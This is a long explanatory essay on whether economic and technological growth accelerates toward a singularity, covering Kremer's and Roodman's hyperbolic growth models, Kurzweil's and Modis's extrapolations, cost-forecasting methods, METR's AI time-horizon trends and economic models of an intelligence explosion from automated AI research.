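In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism for hyperbolic growth that does not depend on coalitions. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a field or a plough. If everyone has the same small chance of making a useful discovery, twice as many people make twice as many discoveries, and everyone benefits from each one. Better techniques produce more food, so more children survive and the population grows until it is back at subsistence. The larger population then makes discoveries faster.

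A little algebra shows why this leads to a finite date. Suppose output is A·N^α, where A is the level of technology and α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per head is then A·N^(α−1). If population always adjusts until output per head equals a subsistence level m, then

N^(1−α) = A/m

so population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α at one half, for example, techniques that are 1 per cent better support 2 per cent more people. If technology in turn grows at a rate proportional to N, because more people have more ideas, the growth rate of the population is proportional to N as well. That is von Foerster's equation.

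Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. According to Roodman, he found that the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, compared with a power of 1 in the simple version. His data for this estimate ended in 1960, just before birth rates fell across the world.

As fertility fell, more food no longer led to more births. Women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, although the world produced far more food per head. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Further progress then made people richer and better educated without increasing their number.

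Some feedback remains after this change, because richer societies can pay for more research and educated people may each have more ideas. But the share of people who do research can't rise above 100%. The acceleration that came from population growth has ended, and a similar loop could start only if something else, such as AI, did the thinking that additional people used to do.

### Roodman's model and the year 2047

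Roodman applied the same kind of feedback to gross world product and allowed for chance. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is gross world product, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is a constant gain or loss, such as depreciation. B, the scale effect, measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. B corresponds to φ − 1 in Sandberg's equation, so if B is positive and there are no shocks, a large enough economy reaches infinity on a fixed date.

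Shocks turn the single date into a range. They also have lasting effects, because an economy shrunk by a disaster grows more slowly afterwards. In one of Roodman's examples, an epidemic or a change in climate delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. A run of good or bad luck could also look like a separate growth mode, so an apparent step in the record is compatible with a single accelerating process.

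Roodman's preferred estimate uses data since 10,000 BC and puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the world economy then raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. Starting from the output of 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the model's possible futures, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes that the equation is right, so it shouldn't be taken literally. Most of the historical figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories, but this is only limited support for the model, because Roodman estimated it from that same history.

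The results also depend on which data he includes. When his estimates go back a million years, the median date is 2060 with annual figures after 1950, and 2041 with one figure per decade. In the 2060 version, an economy that starts at its size a million years ago has a 98 per cent chance of never taking off, whereas in the preferred version, one that starts in 10,000 BC is almost certain to take off.

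A date as early as 2047 also requires faster growth than the world had in 2019. Without shocks or depreciation, an economy growing at a rate g reaches infinity after 1/(B·g) years. With B at 0.55 and growth at its 2000 to 2019 pace of about 3.7 per cent a year, that takes about 50 years, until 2069. To reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. The model has no term for birth rates, so it can account for the slower growth of recent decades only as the result of random shocks.

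Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found another date for the singularity, 2052 plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economy. Yakovenko points out that they also tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and that each fitted well with a slightly different exponent. Dates 20 years apart can therefore fit the same population history.

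Roodman calls the explosion in 2047 "crazy" and does not offer it as a forecast. He contrasts it with a more conventional view, in which population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less. He concludes from the conflict that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, which appears in standard models only when economists assume it. He also concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

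He illustrates the instability with a simulation in which technology, capital, population and skills all feed one another. In one run, everything except population starts at 0.03117, and the economy stagnates for a very long time before growing explosively around 1800. In the other, the starting value is 0.03107, about a third of a per cent lower, and the economy sinks into permanent poverty. The instability is a better-supported conclusion than the date, because it follows from feedback among the causes of growth and does not depend on an exact estimate of B. The feedback must still be strong, however, and the fall in birth rates has made that less certain.

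### How good are the early figures?

Garfinkel's objection that many early population figures are guesses applies to smooth curves as well as to steps, and Roodman's account of his sources gives it considerable support. The widely used estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but they are not independent, because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. One historical population database lists its margins of error as 1 per cent for 2000, 5 per cent for 1900, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

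One of the two early population figures behind Hanson's hunting mode may be an arithmetic error. It comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, who multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre and reported half a million people. The product is about 9.7 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed there was an error. Roodman went back to estimates from 1960, which he thinks nobody has clearly improved on.

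Early output is even less certain. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no figures for income per head, so he assumed it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows incomes falling slightly in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death struck, although historians think average incomes in Europe rose afterwards. More seriously, the assumption builds a link between population and income into the data before anyone fits a curve.

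Roodman checked whether such errors matter by raising or lowering every figure in line with its uncertainty. The scale effect stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date between 2043 and 2050. This answers the worry that early figures are all too high or all too low, but not Garfinkel's, because errors that vary from one century to the next can create or hide an acceleration. Yakovenko's curves have a related weakness, since they may partly describe interpolations between older population estimates. Before 1800 they use a later version of the database with the error margins, and Roodman avoided its population figures because many appear to be such interpolations.

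### Productivity that grows by equal steps

Data for the last century are much better, and they are evidence against acceleration. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. It compares economists' usual assumption, that productivity grows by a steady percentage, with an additive model, in which productivity grows by a steady amount. In Sandberg's equation, the usual assumption has φ = 1 and the additive model has φ = 0, the linear case.

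By one estimate, if American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5 per cent at first, but only half as much after 40 years, when productivity had doubled and the yearly increase was unchanged. On this view, the slowdown in productivity growth needs no special cause. Output per worker can still rise by larger and larger amounts, because more productive economies accumulate more capital.

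They tested the two models on American data from 1890 to 2022, asking each to forecast productivity ten years ahead. The typical error was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential one, on a scale where productivity in 1890 is 1. They gave the exponential model a 90 per cent weight at the outset, yet almost all the weight had moved to the additive model by the end. It also won in 22 of 23 countries. (The exception in their table is Greece, although their text names Ireland.)

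The size of the step changes over longer periods. In the United States it more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950, which neither model could have predicted. In an earlier paper, from 2022, Philippon finds that productivity in the leading economies grew roughly linearly from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930 and from 1930 until today, with a different step in each period. Hanson's history also consists of long steady periods with abrupt changes between them, but the percentage rate of growth stays the same within each of his modes, whereas it falls within each of Philippon's periods.

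Allowing for such breaks could make almost any model fit, so Jones and colleagues gave the exponential model breaks too. It still did worse than the additive model, even when it had two breaks and the additive model had only one. But they acknowledge that they cannot reject models that curve upwards more gently than an exponential. Their evidence against steady percentage growth in productivity since 1930 is strong, but their evidence that productivity grows in steps of exactly equal size is weaker.

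### Jumps, acceleration or neither

Growth has clearly not followed one exponential since farming began, nor has population followed one hyperbola up to the present. Something also certainly changed between about 1700 and 1900. If Yakovenko's slower curve had continued, the world would have had about 0.7 billion people in 1900. It had about 1.65 billion, and a 5 per cent error in that figure would not explain the gap.

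The date and abruptness of the change are much less certain. Yakovenko's break around 1693 corresponds to only about a million extra people a year, while a 25 per cent error in the population of 1700 is about 145 million people. The choice of graph also affects how abrupt the change looks. When Roodman plots output against the years remaining until 2050, with both on logarithmic scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle undulations" around a straight line. Hanson treats the same undulations as changes of mode.

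Better statistical methods are unlikely to settle this with the existing data. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow had forty years of annual American data, with a break around 1930. Jones and colleagues found that it was impossible to tell from those data whether productivity was growing linearly or exponentially. For most of history there is at best one rough population estimate per century, so it is even harder to tell steady growth from slow acceleration within the farming era.

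Since about 1970, population growth has slowed and productivity has risen roughly linearly, which fits neither a jump nor an acceleration. Roodman thinks this could be a temporary departure from a much longer acceleration, and the record does not rule that out. The additive model predicts that American productivity will grow by about 0.7 per cent in 2047, Roodman's median year for infinite output. The forecasts differ so much because Roodman assumes that a larger economy still speeds up its own growth, as it did when more food meant more people, while the additive model has no such feedback.

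## Can trends in technology be extrapolated?

Many individual technologies have yearly figures for cost or performance, which are much better data than a population estimate every century or so. If these trends continue reliably, a forecaster could project them without first settling whether the whole economy grew in jumps. Ray Kurzweil has made the boldest such projection, extrapolating from the history of computing to a singularity in 2045.

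### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Each follows an S-curve, growing nearly exponentially at first and then levelling off as it approaches a limit. A successor then takes over and improves faster, because people build it with tools and knowledge from the old technology. Fisher and Severini describe how he gets steady exponential growth out of this "cascade of S-curves". Kurzweil calls the overall pattern the law of accelerating returns. His main example is computing, in which electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, while a dollar bought more and more computation.

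In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at its final rate gives a total of 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extends the law to the whole history of the universe, which Kurzweil divides into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed:

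1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology, with information in machines and their designs.
5. The merger of human intelligence with technology.
6. The spread of intelligence from Earth through the rest of the universe.

The singularity begins the fifth of Kurzweil's six epochs. He dated it to 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he keeps the six epochs and the date, places the present in the fourth epoch, and expects AI to reach human level by 2029.

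Kurzweil's date of 2045 is therefore when an exponential passes a threshold he chose, not a finite-time singularity. His choice of threshold has little effect on the date. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times lower brings the date forward by only ten years. The date depends far more on whether the doubling continues.

The early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about that. In this example, all three quantities start at 1 and at first double in each period:

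| Period | Exponential | S-curve with limit 1,000 | S-curve with limit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

If the data have errors of 10 or 15 per cent, nobody could tell after four periods whether the limit was 100, 1,000 or far higher. Kurzweil can reply that the limit of one technology doesn't matter if another replaces it, but the successor has to arrive in time. If each technology has ten times the limit of the last and successors arrive at equal intervals, the chain grows exponentially. If one is late, progress stops near the old limit until it arrives. In computing, a successor has arrived each time so far, which is partly why it is the favourite example. Airliners have had no such successor and fly no faster today than in the 1960s.

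### One list of milestones, two forecasts

Kurzweil plotted lists of major events from the Big Bang onwards to show that acceleration began long before computing. The forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled one of these lists in 2002, with 28 milestones from thirteen sources, but he drew the opposite conclusion from it. He returned to the list in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024).

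Modis assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He also assumed that all 28 are equally important. The complexity of each is then simply 1 divided by the gap that follows it, so a milestone with a gap of 45 years scores about 0.022. The last milestone on the list, from the 1990s, has no score because its successor has not come. Modis fitted a logistic curve, another name for an S-curve, and an exponential to the other 27. They forecast the next five milestones as follows:

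| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis sees no milestone of comparable importance since the 1990s and concludes that the exponential has failed. He is right about this curve, but it is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half the previous one, so the curve reaches a singularity in about 2022. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is more than twenty years later, and the missing milestones do not test his prediction.

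The case for the logistic curve is also weak. Modis acknowledges that the two curves fit the data about equally well except at the most recent point, which the exponential overestimates. His forecast that change is about to slow therefore depends heavily on that one point, and also on who chooses the milestones. Someone compiling the list today might well add the AI systems that learned to converse and write programs in the early 2020s. That milestone would be about ten years too early for the logistic curve and more than ten years too late for the exponential.

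Modis supports the logistic curve with an argument from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, the mixture is easy to describe at the start, when the cream lies on top, and at the end, when the cream is everywhere. The mixture is most complex in between. He thinks the complexity of human life will fall in the same way. But the coffee cup is a closed system, and Modis acknowledges that the milestones describe an open one. The comparison gives no reason to expect a decline this century.

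Hindsight is a problem for both curves. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so a list of great events will tend to get denser towards the date of its compilation. Suppose that a historian picks one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from a hundred million, and so on down to ten years. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, and history appears to accelerate towards a singularity in the historian's own lifetime. A historian who did the same in 1500 would have found the singularity in the sixteenth century. Modis drew on thirteen sources to avoid relying on one person's choices, but that does not remove a bias they all share. (He did check whether including cosmic events distorts the result, and found that dropping the first two milestones hardly changes the curves.)

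### Forecasting the cost of a technology

Costs avoid this problem because nobody has to decide afterwards which years were important. Two simple rules describe how costs fall. Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Wright's law, from a 1936 paper on aircraft production, is that cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

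Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart in practice. If cumulative production Q grows exponentially, as e^(gt), and cost falls as Q^(−w), which is Wright's law, then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested both laws and several rivals on 62 technologies, and the two performed about equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law does only slightly better and that the two usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. Their forecasts would differ if production suddenly sped up or stopped, because Wright's law would then predict a change in the rate at which costs fall and Moore's law would not.

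Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts can be trusted. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is improving, and n is a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises costs in every later year. For each past date, Farmer and Lafond then estimated μ using only the previous six years of data and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

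If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, and it is the larger term when the forecast covers more years than the historical record. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted until Farmer and Lafond allowed each year's shock to carry over partly into the next. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, there are signs that progress was slightly slower than predicted.

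Their own example is solar panels. A watt of capacity cost $0.82 in 2013, about 2,330 times less than in 1956 after inflation. The price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year, with a typical yearly shock of 15 per cent, over 33 yearly changes. With these values and their correction for shocks that carry over, the forecasts from 2013 are:

| Year | Middle forecast per watt | 95 per cent range |
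|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The forecast for 2014 could be wrong by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, and the one for 2030 by a factor of nearly 8. The trend is still informative, because the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is only about 5 per cent.

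This success has limits. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 they dropped. Early forecasters could not have known that nuclear power would be an exception, and for decades American experts forecast its costs at about a third of the actual figure. Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. The typical yearly shock is about 10 per cent for a technology whose cost falls by about 10 per cent a year, and roughly four times as large for one whose cost falls by about 40 per cent a year, as with transistors.

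### Measured trends in AI

AI is improving at least as fast as transistors did, but the records of its progress are much shorter. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. A system with a five-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though it may need far less time itself.

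METR (2026) revised its tasks in January 2026 and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole record, but every 131 days since 2023. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 48-fold at the first rate and about 330-fold at the second. Some of the change came from the revised tasks, since the old ones had given a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, made a forecast that month that shows how quickly a change of slope can matter. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), the leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. She guessed 24, in case the recent trend was faster. In February a new model scored about 12 hours, and by early March she expected more than 100 by December. But the 95 per cent range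 for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were too hard for the model. She also wondered whether horizons of several weeks mean much, since people usually divide projects that long into shorter pieces.

The slope of the trend is better established than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 131 days, an error of that size would shift the date at which any given horizon is reached by only about five months.

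But multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A bend in the time-horizon curve can result from this uneven relationship between task length and difficulty, as well as from a change in the rate of AI progress.

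Growth in AI computing capacity, by contrast, has slowed. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extrapolating the 2023 rate for two more years would have given 36-fold growth instead of about sixfold. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, sees some evidence of further slowing, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

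The rate also depends on the measure. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the total stock of AI chips instead of new sales. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures how much work the chips can do when running AI agents, which reflects improvements that raw computing speed does not capture.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
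|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity, 2023 | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| New computing capacity, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Length of tasks, whole record | 3.6-fold | 6.5 months |
| Length of tasks, since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 4.3 months |

All of these quantities have grown exponentially for years at a time, so projecting them a year ahead is reasonable, but projecting them a decade ahead is much riskier. Growth in new computing capacity slowed after 2023, while the length of tasks grew faster than before. A forecaster who expected task length to follow computing capacity would have wrongly predicted that its growth would slow. The latest scores don't show AI progress slowing with computing capacity either. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart,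 2026) reports that in November Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, above the earlier trend. If AI comes to do much of the research that improves AI, the rate of progress could change again.

### From a price or a score to its use

A correct forecast of a technology's cost does not show how much people will use it. Farmer and Lafond partly address this question by calculating the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. If a rival to solar panels cost a third as much in 2013 and its price stayed the same, the middle forecast is that solar panels would match that price after about eleven years, and the chance that they would be cheaper in 2030 is about 72 per cent. But panels are only part of the price of solar electricity. Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of a solar installation had not fallen as fast, and their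 figures do not cover how willing people are to build one or how a power grid would meet demand at night.

Test scores are even further removed from practical use, because testers choose tasks that they can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but AI did worse where the work needed judgement. When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

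In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap by comparing test results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own work. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The lengths implied by test scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into task lengths, and the companies' everyday work differs from METR's tasks in more than difficulty. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Even if AI improved as quickly at the companies' own work as on the tests, it would take nearly two years, at the faster of METR's two rates, to reach the task length that the tests already imply. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

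## What could cause the next transition?

People did most of the research behind the AI trends measured so far. If AI systems take over that research, better AI would produce more research, which would produce better AI. This loop is the most widely discussed possible cause of another transition, because it could speed up progress without more human researchers or more chips.

Machines that can design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although Good argued in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow. If the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before, then no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first, however long the series continues.

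*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells a numerical example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the example, computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems take over the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling, the AI systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. The example assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, but in practice later doublings have taken much more.

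### Research effort, duplication and harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation in 1995 that allows for this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI:

A′ = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

A is software quality. It doubles, for instance, when a new method needs only half as much computing power, or compute, to train an equally good system. E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The two exponents are easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

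A′/A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work, and at 0.75, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 68 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles, unless research effort increases. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, farming and drug development, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

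Dividing λ by β gives the returns ratio, r. Each doubling of research effort sustains r doublings of software quality.

Once AI systems do all the research, this ratio determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is 0.7, keeping up the pace after software efficiency doubles would take 2.7 times the research effort, but effort only doubles, so progress slows down. If r is 1, it takes exactly twice the effort and the pace stays the same. If r is 1.39, it takes only 65 per cent more effort, so progress accelerates and the equation has a finite-time singularity. Growing human populations once produced more ideas in much the same way, but AI researchers can multiply far faster than people.

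Research must be largely automated before the loop can sustain itself. Suppose doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1 because a fixed human staff still contributes the rest. Progress then keeps accelerating only if s times r is above 1. With r at 1.39, s must be above 0.72. Below that, AI can still speed up research, but the speed-up fades as ideas get harder to find.

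### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, so the next doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and so on. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. The 17 months begin when AI has taken over all AI research, which has not happened yet.

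With the same numbers, software quality becomes infinite about two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

The values of λ and β are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for three fields: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field. For software quality, they used earlier estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance had fallen, and assumed a constant rate.

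Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 but are very uncertain. The 90 per cent interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Software also improved while compute was growing rapidly, and some improvements are worth much more on large systems than on small ones, so r might be lower if compute stopped growing. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a system's main training. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one.

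The value of λ is suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.6, whereas duplicated work would keep the factor below 2. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the data determine the ratio r more precisely than either exponent. The ratio may be enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ − β. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17 when λ is 1, and about 32 months when λ is 0.7.

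The 17-month calculation also leaves out any jump in the workforce at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that would equal the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If research effort suddenly rose ten-thousandfold and λ were 1.40, the equation implies that progress would be about 400,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object to such extrapolations because even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

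### What slow tasks do to the whole

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a general version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They argue that whatever is essential and hard to improve may hold back growth, however fast everything else gets better.

If a project has ten steps of one month each, and AI makes nine of them ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 months instead of ten, which is 5.3 times as fast. If AI makes those nine steps a hundred times as fast, the project takes about 1.1 months. Even if they took no time, the remaining step would still take a month, so the project can never be more than ten times as fast.

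Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a gap like this in software development, where AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. This would happen if writing code were a little over a third of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster. But the extra code might also be less useful than the rest, which would produce the same gap even if no other step held releases back.

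In AI research, the scarce input is likely to be compute for experiments. The CES formula that Hanson used to combine growth modes can describe how far AI labour could make up for a shortage of it:

pace = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is AI labour and K is compute, both measured relative to their starting levels, and ρ shows how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can raise the pace only so far:

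| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2-fold |
| −0.5 | 4-fold |
| −0.2 | 32-fold |
| −0.1 | 1,024-fold |
| 0 | no limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through the case of ρ = −0.2, and quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate of ρ exists. This is a serious gap because a small change in ρ turns a modest speed-up into an enormous one. A 32-fold speed-up would compress a year of progress into less than two weeks, but it would not last, because once research effort stops growing, and with β close to 1, software quality rises by roughly equal amounts each year.

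Fixed compute weakens the loop even if ρ is 0. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's budget that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research input, leaving labour a weight of one-third. The same calculation as for partial automation, with s at one-third, lowers r from 1.39 to 0.46. All three of their central estimates then fall below 1.

They also measured research input at OpenAI directly for 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency grew about threefold. With the same weights, these rates give an r of about 0.96 before any reduction for fixed compute. The true figure is probably higher, because OpenAI also drew on outside research, which grew more slowly.

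Much of the disagreement depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest AI systems. Earlier work by Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu found that researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute if small experiments are enough, but not if experiments must grow with the largest systems. More efficient software doesn't solve this problem on its own, because it also lets companies train still larger systems, which then need larger experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. The results would be much better evidence than another fit to paper counts.

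### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's correction applies even if r is above 1 and compute is plentiful. (He uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is φ in Sandberg's equation. With Chan and colleagues' estimates, it also comes to 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the returns ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.)

Sandberg's survey already included growth that is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. In continuous equations this happens only in a narrow range of cases, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal outcome once a model accounts for the fact that AI improves in rounds. Developers have to design, train and deploy each system before it can help with the next one, and the time this takes is called the generation time.

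The table compares two imaginary series of AI systems, both starting from a quality of 1. In the first, every generation takes six months, and quality is multiplied by 2, then 4, then 8 and so on. In the second, quality rises by only 1 each time, but each generation takes half as long as the last.

| Generation | Fixed time: month completed | Quality | Shrinking time: month completed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
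| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 64 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 1,024 | 11.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 32,768 | 11.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 60 | 36 million billion | 11.99 | 11 |

The first series is far more impressive, but it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many generations fit into any period. The second passes every finite level before month 12. A finite-time singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is finite. Generation times that halve at each step meet this condition, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit.

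In the first series, quality doubles ever more quickly although the generation time never changes. A shrinking doubling time in AI progress would therefore not be enough to conclude that a finite-time singularity was near.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same conclusion from Chan and colleagues' own equation. They add a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research, and the singularity disappears. What remains is still extraordinarily fast. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of doublings completed would eventually grow by about 39 per cent every three months. (In a version with no delay but with random discoveries, they find that the singularity still requires r above 1, but its date becomes a range.)

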